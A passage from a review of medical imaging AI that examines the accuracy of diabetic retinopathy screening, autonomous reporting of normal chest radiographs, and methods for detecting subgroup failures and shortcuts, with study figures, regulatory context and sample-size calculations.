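| OphtAI | 89.8% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 56% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 88.9% | 44.0% | 65% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 82.2% | 19.1% | 51% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 76.2% | 13.5% | 36% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 81.9% | 24.6% | 56% |

Most of the missed disease was mild retinopathy with signs of macular disease. Every system flagged at least 95.8% of the proliferative cases, so the misses were less dangerous than you would expect from the overall figures. People also disagree about the milder cases, and some of the apparent misses may be errors in the reference grades.

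The last column shows a weakness in the quality checks. MONA flagged only about a third of the visits that human graders had found ungradable, and cleared the rest. In a triage scheme, those people would wait a year or more for their next photograph. The software may have been able to read some images that the graders could not, but nobody knows how many of these people had disease. When Rudnicka and colleagues counted ungradable visits as cases that the software should flag, MONA's sensitivity fell from 84.2% to 75.2% overall, and from 76.2% to 59.1% in people aged 75 and over. EyeArt's fell by less than one percentage point in both groups. Part of EyeArt's advantage comes from flagging more people in general, including three times as many healthy people as MONA.

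Differences by ethnicity depended on the system. DRISTi found 91.0% of referable disease in White people and 83.9% in Black people, while MONA found 82.5% and 84.0%. DRISTi also raised more false alarms in White people (54.4%, against 37.8% in Black people), so using the same operating threshold for both groups may explain part of its gap in detection. For moderate, severe and proliferative retinopathy, each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between subgroups, but by up to seven between age groups.

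Human graders also do worse with older patients. In eight years of data from two London programmes, first-stage graders correctly referred 99.4% of active proliferative cases in people under 30 and 91.7% in people aged 75 and over. Rudnicka and colleagues think cataracts and small pupils are the likely reason for both declines.

Only eight of the 25 invited companies took part, and those with weaker products may have stayed away. The London images were new to all the systems, and the research team had no commercial interest in the result.

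### Clear images and misread disease

A quality check can help only when the image is poor. In the IDx-DR trial, the software failed to diagnose 35 people with more than mild disease. It rejected the images of ten, who could then be referred, but the other 25 received a negative result after their images passed the check. People could also grade the images of the 11 proliferative cases that one algorithm missed among the veterans. A chest radiograph of an untreated pneumothorax can be sharp too, so a check on focus and exposure would not stop a classifier that relies on drains from missing it.

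A sharp photograph can also lack the necessary information. Macular edema thickens the retina, which is hard to see in a flat picture. In the IDx-DR trial, OCT scans showed edema at the centre of the macula in 19 participants, but the reading centre recognised it in only six from its photographs, even though those were three-dimensional. IDx-DR gave a positive result for 16 of the 19, perhaps because many of them had other signs of retinopathy. Disease can also lie outside the frame, and the trial's reference photographs covered more than twice the area the software analysed.

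Other eye diseases also pass the check. IDx-DR flagged five of the 11 participants who had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma. According to the product's instructions, it detects only diabetic retinopathy, but a patient told that the eye test was negative may not know this.

### Whose images fail

Rejected images come mainly from people whose eyes are hard to photograph. In the IDx-DR trial, 29% of participants with a clouded or unassessable lens were left out of the accuracy analysis, compared with 5% of the others. They were left out because the software rejected their images or because their reference grades were missing. In London, the width of the published confidence intervals implies that human graders could not grade roughly 7% of visits by people aged 75 and over, compared with 2.8% of visits at all ages.

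Race may matter too. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in race or mean age between the participants they could analyse and the 73 they could not. But 47% of those 73 were Black, compared with 28% of those analysed, and 48% were 65 or older, compared with 31%. Simple tests of both differences give p-values below 0.01, although these two comparisons were picked out of several. Lee and colleagues note that retinal pigment varies between ethnic groups and may affect photograph quality. In their data, however, Atlanta had four times Seattle's share of African American patients and far fewer ungradable visits, so good technique can apparently outweigh any such effect.

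An accuracy figure that excludes ungradable images therefore applies to a younger group with clearer eyes than the population a programme has to screen. Referring people whose images are ungradable can help them, because a specialist may find a cataract that needs treatment. But the referral is a burden if the hospital is far away, and it doesn't protect people who don't attend.

Rudnicka and colleagues also calculated the effect of a safeguard that does not depend on the photograph: having human graders also review everyone whose eyesight measured 6/12 or worse, about half the normal sharpness. The lowest sensitivity of any system would rise from 84% to 87%, and the smallest share of visits any system sent to a grader would rise from 23% to 35%.

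## Reporting normal chest radiographs without a radiologist

In the triage scheme tested in London, software would clear eye photographs that show no sign of disease and leave the rest to human graders. Several companies propose a similar division of work for chest radiographs. The software would issue the final report when it classifies an image as normal with high confidence, and radiologists would read all other images.

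A false alarm does little harm under this scheme, because the image goes to a radiologist, who would have read it anyway. But if the AI confidently labels an abnormal image as normal, nobody reviews the image and the finding is missed.

Products reach the decision in different ways. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, describe software from the British company Behold.ai that averages the outputs of several networks into one abnormality score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold, the software labels the image "high confidence normal". Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, another commercial product, gives ten separate abnormality scores from 0 to 100. It was not designed to identify normal images, so Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest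 radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, calculated

normality = 100 − highest abnormality score

With this formula, a disease outside the ten categories has no score of its own to lower the normality.

### How a rare subgroup can supply most of the harm

Suppose such a system has a sensitivity of 99%, so it misses 100 of 10,000 abnormal radiographs. One subgroup makes up 2% of the abnormal images, or 200, and the software finds only 80% of these. It therefore misses 40 of them, which is 40% of all its misses. Its sensitivity for the other 9,800 images is 99.4%, so the overall figure gives no hint of the problem. In general,

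subgroup's share of misses = f × (1 − s_g) / (1 − s)

where f is the subgroup's share of the abnormal images, s_g the sensitivity for the subgroup and s the overall sensitivity.

Testing the subgroup separately takes more cases than most studies have. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − m)^n. For 20 cases, this chance falls to 5% when m is 13.9%, so a study in which the software catches all 20 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 14% (the 95% upper bound). Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes 299 cases without a single miss. If the subgroup makes up 2% of abnormal images, finding 299 cases means collecting about 15,000 abnormal radiographs.

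Patients with a collapsed lung but no chest drain are an obvious subgroup to worry about. Under the definition of "normal" that Smith and colleagues used, any medical device other than ECG leads and clips makes an image abnormal. A patient with a drain should therefore go to a radiologist even if the software misses the collapsed lung, but a patient without one depends on the software detecting the trapped air. If the software had learned to rely on drains, the collapsed lungs it missed would be among the images that nobody reads. None of the evaluations described below reports sensitivity separately for undrained cases.

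### Two Danish studies

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial product on standard back-to-front radiographs of 1,529 adults. *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* (Morton, 2023) identifies the product as ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. The images came from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region in January 2020. Two thoracic radiologists set the reference labels and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the software's answers. They judged 429 images normal and 1,100 abnormal, including 617 with critical findings.

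The software classified 130 images as normal. Of these, 120 were normal, which is 28.0% of the normal images and 7.8% of all images. The other ten were abnormal, including one of the 617 critical cases, so the software's sensitivity for any abnormality was 99.1%. A random selection of 130 images would have included about 94 abnormal ones, 52 of them critical.

Only one of the ten missed images showed a critical finding, a subtle pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* (2023), a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, notes that the original radiology report had also described his image as normal. A CT scan five hours later showed the pneumonia.

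The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical findings. This comparison favors the software, which sent 91.5% of all images to a radiologist, because high sensitivity is easier to reach when most images are flagged. The researchers also judged the radiologists by the text of their reports, which often omits known or unimportant findings. Such omissions are a less convincing explanation for the 39 critical cases that the reports missed.

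Plesner led a second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), to find out how strict the threshold should be. It used radiographs taken of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals in the first 12 days of January 2020, so the two studies may share some patients. Two thoracic radiologists labelled 1,231 images remarkable and 730 unremarkable, a category that allowed predefined minor findings. The vendor adapted its product to give each image a single score, the highest of 85 scaled scores for individual findings.

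The table shows three possible thresholds. The last two columns are calculated from the published sensitivities and are approximate.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable images cleared (of 730) | Remarkable images missed (of 1,231) | Share of automatic reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | 25 | 6.1% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears about 15 more unremarkable images for each additional miss. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only about three per additional miss, so a hospital gains little from that step. The position of the strictest threshold, which looks best, depends on the one or two remarkable images with the lowest scores, so another sample of patients could move it considerably. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same images they tested on.

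To compare the severity of the errors, the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the radiology reports, 87.2%, so that each missed 158 remarkable images. A thoracic radiologist then graded the misses without knowing whether the software or the report had made them.

| Severity of the missed finding | Software | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
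| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

Only the difference in critical misses was statistically significant (p = 0.01). In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, Plesner suggests that radiologists make less serious errors because they consider the patient's clinical situation when interpreting an image, and the software does not. Software that only matched a radiologist's sensitivity would therefore do more harm than the radiologist. In this study, the software's critical misses became as rare as those in the reports once its sensitivity reached 95.4%.

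RSNA also describes individual errors. At every threshold, the software missed a faint new rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman, which the radiology report had also missed. At the 98% sensitivity threshold, it also missed a catheter that may have entered the wrong vein in a 64-year-old man, and a tumour in a 67-year-old woman that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had reported the tumour and referred her for a CT scan, but at this threshold she would have received an automatic normal report.

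### What software missed in other evaluations

Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, ran ChestLink on 9,579 radiographs from primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. One of the researchers worked for Oxipit. The paper compares its results with those of Dyer and colleagues, who tested Behold.ai's software in 2021. Schalekamp and colleagues tested Lunit's product on 1,670 radiographs from two Dutch hospitals, using a conservative threshold for classifying an image as normal. The table lists the most serious findings in images that the software classified as normal.

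| Evaluation | Images called normal | Most serious findings missed |
|---|---|---|
| Dyer and colleagues | 584 | Two lung masses, one nodule, one consolidation |
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues | 1,701 | Four slightly enlarged hearts, four faint lung opacities, one small pleural effusion |
| Schalekamp and colleagues | 314 | A mass at the root of the lung, a small consolidation, suspected minor scarring from tuberculosis, a nodule |

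Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. CT scans had shown that the nodule in the Dutch study was a stable lymph node, but they also confirmed that the mass at the root of the lung was real. Schalekamp and colleagues think the software may have missed the mass because its score for a widened mediastinum, the central part of the chest, covers only the upper mediastinum.

At the researchers' conservative threshold, the software identified 53% of the normal images and missed four of 501 urgent findings. At the manufacturer's default threshold, which is meant for finding abnormalities, it identified 92% and missed 28. It missed none of the 19 critical cases at either threshold, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be as high as 15%.

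The Oulu sensitivity of 99.8% depends on how the researchers defined an error. After they removed errors in the automatic reading of the reports, there were 156 images that the software had called normal and the original report had called abnormal. Two radiologists judged that 147 of these showed at most insignificant findings, such as healed rib fractures or slight thickening of the lung's lining. They did not systematically re-read the images that both the software and the original report had called normal, so if both missed a disease, the software's answer would count as correct. The researchers had no demographic information, so they could not say which kinds of patient the nine remaining misses affected.

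A much larger evaluation at University Hospital Birmingham compared ChestLink with 82,761 clinical reports. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, the software confidently reported 9,821 images as normal, 26.5% of those that clinicians had called normal. In 426 cases, the software classified as normal an image in which clinicians had reported an abnormality. Fifteen of these disagreements were clinically significant, roughly one for every 650 automatic reports. The summary does not name the 15 findings or describe the patients.

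The largest prospective study, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, comes from preventive screening in Moscow. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) report clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05% of cases, which is nearly 290 people in a study of 575,549 radiographs. Software sorted 54.8% of the radiographs autonomously.

Their review covers 11 studies and concludes that the technology is ready for clinical practice, but its pooled figures are unreliable. It lists a specificity of 100% for the Moscow study, which would mean that all of the roughly 260,000 images the software did not clear as normal were abnormal. But the review also gives the share of abnormal images in screening as 1% to 20%. Its average automation rate of 42.3% combines percentages of all images with percentages of normal images. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and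 the reviewers rated the quality of their own Moscow study.

### Use in hospitals

Smith and colleagues, all of whom had ties to Behold.ai, give the most detailed account of clinical use. Two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, one in Somerset and one in Calderdale and Huddersfield, began using the software in late 2022 and early 2023 on radiographs requested by family doctors. The company used about 1,000 local images to set a separate threshold for each trust, a sensible precaution because a threshold that works at one hospital often fails at another.

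Over six weeks in 2023, the software processed 4,654 radiographs. For the analysis, the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that the software labelled 930 images (20%) as normal. Radiologists disagreed with 36 of these labels (3.9%). Ten of the 36 images showed long-standing bone abnormalities such as old rib fractures, and nine were too poor or incomplete to count as normal. The researchers argue that many of these findings would not matter to the doctor treating the patient. A looser definition of normal reduces the number of errors from 36 to 22.

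The auditing radiologists considered none of the 36 clinically significant. With 930 images, the true rate of significant errors among the automatic reports could still be about 0.3%. The study cannot give a sensitivity, because nobody relabelled the 3,724 images that the software did not clear.

Smith and colleagues describe the reports as autonomous, but a radiologist checked every one, on average less than four hours after the hospital submitted the image. This check could catch a dangerous miss quickly, but it also meant that the trusts had not yet tried the scheme without a radiologist.

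Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has also not adopted fully autonomous reporting, because a physician must validate a diagnosis before it reaches the patient or the referring doctor. According to a case study published by Oxipit, ChestLink could report 15% to 20% of the hospital's chest radiographs with a sensitivity of 99.9%, based on about 20,000 images. The hospital is also studying whether to lower the sensitivity slightly to automate more images, a trade-off that became very unfavourable in the second Danish study.

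The Leiden hospital takes about 23,000 chest radiographs a year and spends three to four minutes on each. Automating 15% to 20% of them would save roughly 170 to 310 hours a year if normal images took as long as the others, but Schalekamp and colleagues point out that normal images usually take less time.

Some hospitals give the software less autonomy. Oxipit says a German medical centre chose its software for "semi-autonomous" reports, which the software fills in before the radiologist reads the image.

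### What regulators allow

Oxipit's ChestLink has a CE mark, the certification a product needs for sale in the European Union, for reporting on chest radiographs without a radiologist. According to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*, it is meant to automate reports on images that any radiologist would consider normal. It can issue reports only for adults imaged upright in the standard view, so bedridden patients still need a human reader. In 2025 Oxipit said it was still the only company with a CE-certified product for this use. Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that Vara's breast-screening software received a CE certificate, valid in 32 European countries, in September 2026 for autonomous reports on normal examinations.

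A CE mark permits the sale of a product but does not override laws about who may sign a medical report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that UK radiation regulations currently require a human to sign the report, which makes autonomous reporting illegal there. Under data protection law, patients may also refuse a significant decision made entirely by a machine. Oxipit (2025) argues that the UK rules are less of a concern if a radiologist can sign off the generated report and the hospital has strong quality checks. However, reporting is no longer autonomous if the radiologist reads the image before signing, and signing without reading it would offer patients little protection.

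In the United States, recent FDA decisions on chest radiographs concern software that assists a radiologist. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a detection aid, cleared in September 2026, that marks suspected abnormalities. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes Aidoc's First Read, which writes preliminary report text. A breakthrough designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sale of the product. The FDA has authorised autonomous diagnosis with IDx-DR, but that product checks only for diabetic eye disease, whereas a normal chest report implies the absence of dozens of diseases.

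### Professional bodies and the public

The Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body, wants AI-generated content to be clearly identified and verified by a named human author. This requirement, which accompanies its *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), rules out reports that nobody has checked. In its 2026 position paper, *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare*, the College calls for a national system to monitor AI tools after hospitals install them and a national deliberation on liability. In a joint statement, the College, radiographers and medical physicists ask for clear, consistent regulation of developers, hospitals and professionals, as reported in the Society of Radiographers' *The AI healthcare ‘revolution’ must be led by expert clinicians* (2026).

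The public seems to share this caution. In a College survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

### Staff shortages against absent review

The first argument for autonomous reporting is that removing normal images from the queue would let radiologists reach the abnormal ones sooner. This matters because a tumour on an unread image is also a missed finding. Nash and colleagues put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30%, rising to 40% by 2028, and estimate that 330,000 X-rays have gone more than 30 days without a report.

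Supporters can also point out that radiologists miss disease. The fair comparison is with a radiologist reading the same image, because automation adds harm only when the radiologist would have caught the finding. The single critical miss in the first Danish study added no harm, since the radiologist had also missed the pneumonia. The tumour missed at the looser threshold in the second study would have been an additional harm. The evidence is therefore good for strictly set software that automates 8% or 9% of images, at least for patients like those in the Danish studies, but weaker for settings that automate 20% or more.

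The main objection is that overall sensitivity is a poor guide to performance in rare subgroups, and the evaluations do not break down their misses in enough detail to measure it. A product installed in 50 hospitals can also make the same mistake in all of them, whereas mistakes vary between radiologists.

Autonomous reporting also removes clinical context. Nash and colleagues note that a radiologist who sees a normal image from a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still recommend a CT scan. An automatic report that reads only "normal" could reassure the doctor who requested it. In their proposed workflow, that doctor can ask a radiologist for a second look, but this helps only if the doctor doubts the report.

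Nobody has settled who would be liable for a missed cancer. The instructions for most current products make the professional who uses them responsible for the decision, which makes little sense when no professional has seen the image. Some would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital. Radiologists might also lose practice at recognising normal images, and their remaining cases would be harder on average. Nash and colleagues suggest giving them a random selection of normal images to read.

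The same selection could serve as an audit, since hospitals would otherwise lose the routine comparisons that reveal reporting errors. But a small random audit finds rare errors slowly. Suppose a hospital issues 10,000 automatic reports a year and 15 of them miss something significant, which is about the rate in Birmingham. If a radiologist re-reads a random 5% of the reports, the chance of finding none of the 15 in a year is about 46%. If six of the 15 patients belonged to one subgroup, the chance of finding none of those six would be about 74%.

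## Finding the subgroups on which a model fails

A small random audit can take years to find errors that affect one kind of patient. Looking for the subgroup directly is quicker, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of doing it. All three require extra work only on the test images, so nobody has to relabel a large training set.

### Advance labels, expert review and clustering

Specialists can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test images by subgroup, which the researchers call schema completion. This gives a separate sensitivity or AUROC for each listed subgroup, and it revealed the lower sensitivity for subtle hip fractures. A professional body could publish a standard list for all developers. But a list covers only the subgroups its writers thought of, and new treatments or diseases can make it out of date. A complete list is also impractical, because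 five characteristics with three values each already define 243 combinations.

In expert review, or error auditing, a radiologist looks through the model's missed cases and false alarms for a recurring feature, then labels that feature across the test set to measure its effect. Expert review uncovered the chest drain problem. It needs less labelling and can reveal a subgroup nobody expected, but it depends on the reviewer noticing the pattern. The reviewer may miss a rare subgroup that produces only a handful of errors, and people can't see some differences between images at all.

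In the third approach, software proposes the groups, using the network's features for each test image and a record of which predictions were wrong. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering. This method places k centres among the images' features, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps. They clustered the test images of one label at a time, with k from 2 to 5. For each k, they chose the two clusters with the largest difference in error rate, considering only clusters of more than 100 images each. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart.

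| Label | Subgroup | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (NIH) | Chest drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Abnormal (MURA) | Metal hardware | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Abnormal (MURA) | Degenerative joint disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

A radiologist comparing the two pneumothorax clusters would probably notice the drains quickly. The limb clusters were almost useless, even though the model did much better on hardware than on degenerative disease. Clustering can isolate a subgroup only if the features separate it from other cases. It also doesn't explain what the images in a cluster have in common, so an expert still has to work that out.

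### Automated subgroup discovery

Olesen and colleagues, who found the ECG cables in atelectasis images, refined most of these steps. They compressed the features to 128 numbers with an extra layer trained on the diagnosis, which tends to preserve the information the model uses. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture, which treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of points, and used a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters.

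The researchers ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). Confident errors raise this score most. A missed pneumothorax with a predicted probability of 0.02 adds 0.96 to the sum of squared differences, while one with a probability of 0.45 adds only 0.30. The ranking also reduced the labelling needed, because the researchers had to check for cables only in samples of 100 images from the best and worst clusters.

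Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied a similar method to a classifier for enlarged hearts. They used CheXpertPlus, a version of CheXpert with many more recorded details about patients and images. They clustered the images using the classifier's scores and features from CLIP, a general image–text model. They fitted 15 clusters on one set of images and measured performance on 22,281 others. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded details such as age, race and other findings.

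The method produces some of that spread. Because the classifier's score helped to form the clusters, one cluster collected images with high scores. Its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 2%, as you would expect from any set of images that a classifier calls positive. The cluster with 10% sensitivity was associated with men with a high body mass index. The published confidence interval implies that this cluster contained only about 35 enlarged hearts, so its true sensitivity could be above 20%, which is still far below the overall 47%.

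Some clusters had a recognisable feature, such as pacemakers. Others did not, and two clusters with similar recorded details had sensitivities of 39% and 15%. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a hospital could defer cases from such a cluster even without knowing why the model fails on them, since the software can assign a new image to a cluster without using its diagnosis.

The choice of features affects which subgroups appear. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a biomedical model, four of the 15 clusters were associated with lung diseases, compared with none before. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training leads a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, so its features may not reveal failures caused by subtle differences in how hospitals take images. An outside model such as CLIP may keep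 more of this information. In the CheXpertPlus experiment, the view and the direction of the X-ray beam were among the characteristics most strongly associated with the clusters.

### CAPRA and missing patient details

Clusters are harder to interpret when a hospital has no record of age, sex or image quality. CAPRA, the July 2026 method of Li and colleagues, estimates these details from the image. Separate networks first predict each characteristic on a chosen list, and CAPRA calibrates their probabilities on a small set of images with recorded details. It then gives each characteristic a weight proportional to

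reliability of the prediction × gap in performance between its groups

An auditor can compare performance across the estimated groups, or a developer can use them in training.

Li and colleagues tested CAPRA on retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays, and used a separate set of handheld retinal photographs as an external test. They checked how often its groups matched the recorded characteristic most closely tied to failure. Agreement was 83% for the main retinal set and 82% for skin lesions, compared with 38% and 29% for groups based on the image alone. On chest X-rays, CAPRA's agreement was 70.5%, slightly below the 72.2% for image-only groups.

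The researchers also added CAPRA to five training methods on the three main datasets. Accuracy in the worst group rose by 1 to 18 percentage points in 14 of 15 comparisons. It fell in the other, on chest X-rays, for the method that had done best there without CAPRA. However, accuracy averaged over the classes fell in four of the 15 comparisons.

CAPRA shares the main limit of advance labelling, which is that someone has to choose the list of attributes. For chest X-rays, the list contained sex, age, view and beam direction but not chest drains, so the audit could not have identified a drain shortcut directly.

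### Changing the image

A performance gap between subgroups doesn't prove that a suspected shortcut caused the gap. Patients with drains, for example, differ from other patients in more than the drain. Editing one feature of an image isolates that feature's effect, as in the earlier experiments with side markers and surgical ink. A drain is harder to edit because it overlaps the chest.

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They added noise to a real image, then steered the model towards a version with or without the object, restricting changes to a small region. To test the method, they trained classifiers on data in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the diseased images contained the object. The table shows how much an edit changed the predicted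 probability on average, regardless of direction.

| Disease and edited object | 50% (no link) | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The change in score grew as the shortcut became more useful in training. But in the first column, an edit can shift the score by 0.12 even when the shortcut did not help the classifier in training, so a small change is little evidence that a classifier uses the shortcut unless it is compared with a baseline like this.

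The drain figures may be too low, because many drains were probably only partly added or removed. After the edits, a drain detector's score changed by only about 0.22 on average, compared with 0.76 for a pacemaker detector. An edit can also change too much. A generator that has learned that drains and pneumothorax occur together may remove the pneumothorax along with the drain. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only diseased images to train the detector that guides the edits.

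Editing images is most useful when the test images contain the same misleading link as the training images. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) notes that ordinary accuracy cannot reveal the shortcut in that case. Its method depends on strong assumptions that real data probably violate, though the edited images may still be useful in practice.

Researchers can also add a disease to an image and check whether the model's scores for other diseases change. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) combines an existing chest X-ray generator with a standard image-editing method, without retraining either. The user supplies a radiograph and a text description of the finding to add. A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 800 edited images and judged 93% realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images meant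 to show them. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%).

The researchers then added one finding at a time to MIMIC-CXR images that had no findings and ran four existing models on the edited images. All four models' scores also changed for findings that the researchers had not tried to add. Ark+ was the least affected, but after the researchers added a lung mass, it still ranked the images 20 to 58 percentile points higher for every other finding.

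Some of these responses may be correct, because the readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of images edited to show edema and in 35% to 50% of those edited to show other findings. Higher scores for an unrelated condition such as a hernia are therefore better evidence of a shortcut. Using edited images in training also raised the AUROC on held-out NIH images by 0.04 to 0.14, depending on the finding.

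### Why encoding does not prove use

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a frozen network's features to test whether they contain information such as the patient's sex or hospital. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that probes could predict age, sex and race from the features of disease classifiers for chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. *Toward universal representations of the living* recommends probing for the hospital, department, device and imaging protocol as a practical audit.

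A successful probe does not prove that the disease classifier uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a network describes each image with two numbers, x and y. The disease layer calculates x + y, and a probe identifies the hospital from x − y. Raising x by 1 and lowering y by 1 changes the hospital signal by 2 but leaves the disease score unchanged. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make the same point with colours and shapes in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, and conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show use.

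Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how well the features of six pretrained networks encode patient characteristics and how much simple classifiers rely on that information. To test reliance, they subtracted the part of the features that could be linearly predicted from a characteristic, then retrained a simple classifier for each of ten findings. Probes could predict sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUROC for the findings by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to predict (0.774), yet removing it lowered the AUROC for the findings by 0.018.

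The test has two limits. Heart failure has real signs on a radiograph, so the drop of 0.018 does not show that the classifiers used a shortcut. The subtraction also left more complex traces of sex in the features, and a small neural network could still predict sex from them with an AUROC of 0.97. A more flexible disease classifier might use those traces.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* takes a more direct approach by checking whether performance gaps between groups change with how strongly a network encodes the characteristic that defines those groups.

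Running many detectors does not guarantee a reliable answer either. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combined more than 20 detection methods in one program. Three of the methods always reported a shortcut in artificial data that contained none. On CheXpert, 6 to 8 of 13 methods flagged sex as a shortcut, but when those three were excluded, only 3 to 5 of the remaining 10 did.

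### Audits and reporting rules

A medical algorithmic audit turns these tests into a safety procedure. *Beyond ideals* describes frameworks in which the auditor, who may be a developer or a clinician, documents the datasets, test results, plans for reducing risk, final decisions and any later changes to the system. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the protocol for a review of randomised trials, lists subgroup testing and exploratory error analysis as ways to identify failures.

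An auditor of a pneumothorax detector might first establish that its purpose is to find untreated patients. The auditor would then measure sensitivity in patients without a chest drain, ask a radiologist to review the missed cases, and decide whether the hospital should use, restrict or reject the software. A new scanner or software version would be a reason to repeat the audit. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends planning subgroup monitoring before deployment and including technical subgroups, such as scans grouped by scanner manufacturer, as well as patient subgroups.

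Reporting standards increasingly call for subgroup results. Bissoto and colleagues cite TRIPOD+AI, which stresses detailed subgroup analyses, and FUTURE-AI and PROBAST+AI, which stress systematic checks for bias. They also cite the EU AI Act's requirements for data governance, human oversight and monitoring of high-risk systems after sale. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

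According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, companies may analyse subgroups by patient characteristics, imaging equipment or type of disease, depending on the product. They may need enough cases for a precise estimate in each subgroup, or they may just report each estimate with its confidence interval. These analyses generally require knowing the important subgroups beforehand.

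Public reporting is often limited even for obvious groups. A review cited by Bissoto and colleagues found that fewer than 19% of FDA-approved AI devices had information on age subgroups and fewer than 4% on race or ethnicity.

### How many cases a subgroup needs

For an expected sensitivity s and a margin of error d, the approximate number of diseased cases needed for a 95% confidence interval is

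n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 140 patients with the disease (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). With 30 such patients, the margin is about 11 points. Healthy patients do not count towards these totals.

Finding 140 pneumothoraces without a drain requires a much larger number of images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported that 20% of pneumothoraces in the NIH test set had no drain, and a later count by Pedersen and colleagues put it at 37%. A hospital would therefore need 700 pneumothoraces at the first rate, or about 380 at the second. If 2% of its chest radiographs show a pneumothorax, it would have to collect 35,000 or about 19,000 radiographs, respectively.

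Comparing two subgroups takes even more cases. A study needs about 200 diseased cases in each subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between sensitivities of 90% and 80%.

Searching many subgroups also produces false alarms. If 15 independent subgroups have no real difference in performance, there is a 54% chance that at least one will look significantly different at the 5% level. Bissoto and colleagues reduced this risk by using a stricter significance threshold, and they measured performance on images not used to form the clusters.

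## Training models not to use a shortcut

Once an audit has traced a failure to a shortcut, a developer can try to retrain the model not to use it. The methods differ mainly in how much information they need about the shortcut. Some need a label on every training image indicating whether the shortcut is present, others need such labels on a small set of images, and a few need none.

### With a shortcut label on every image

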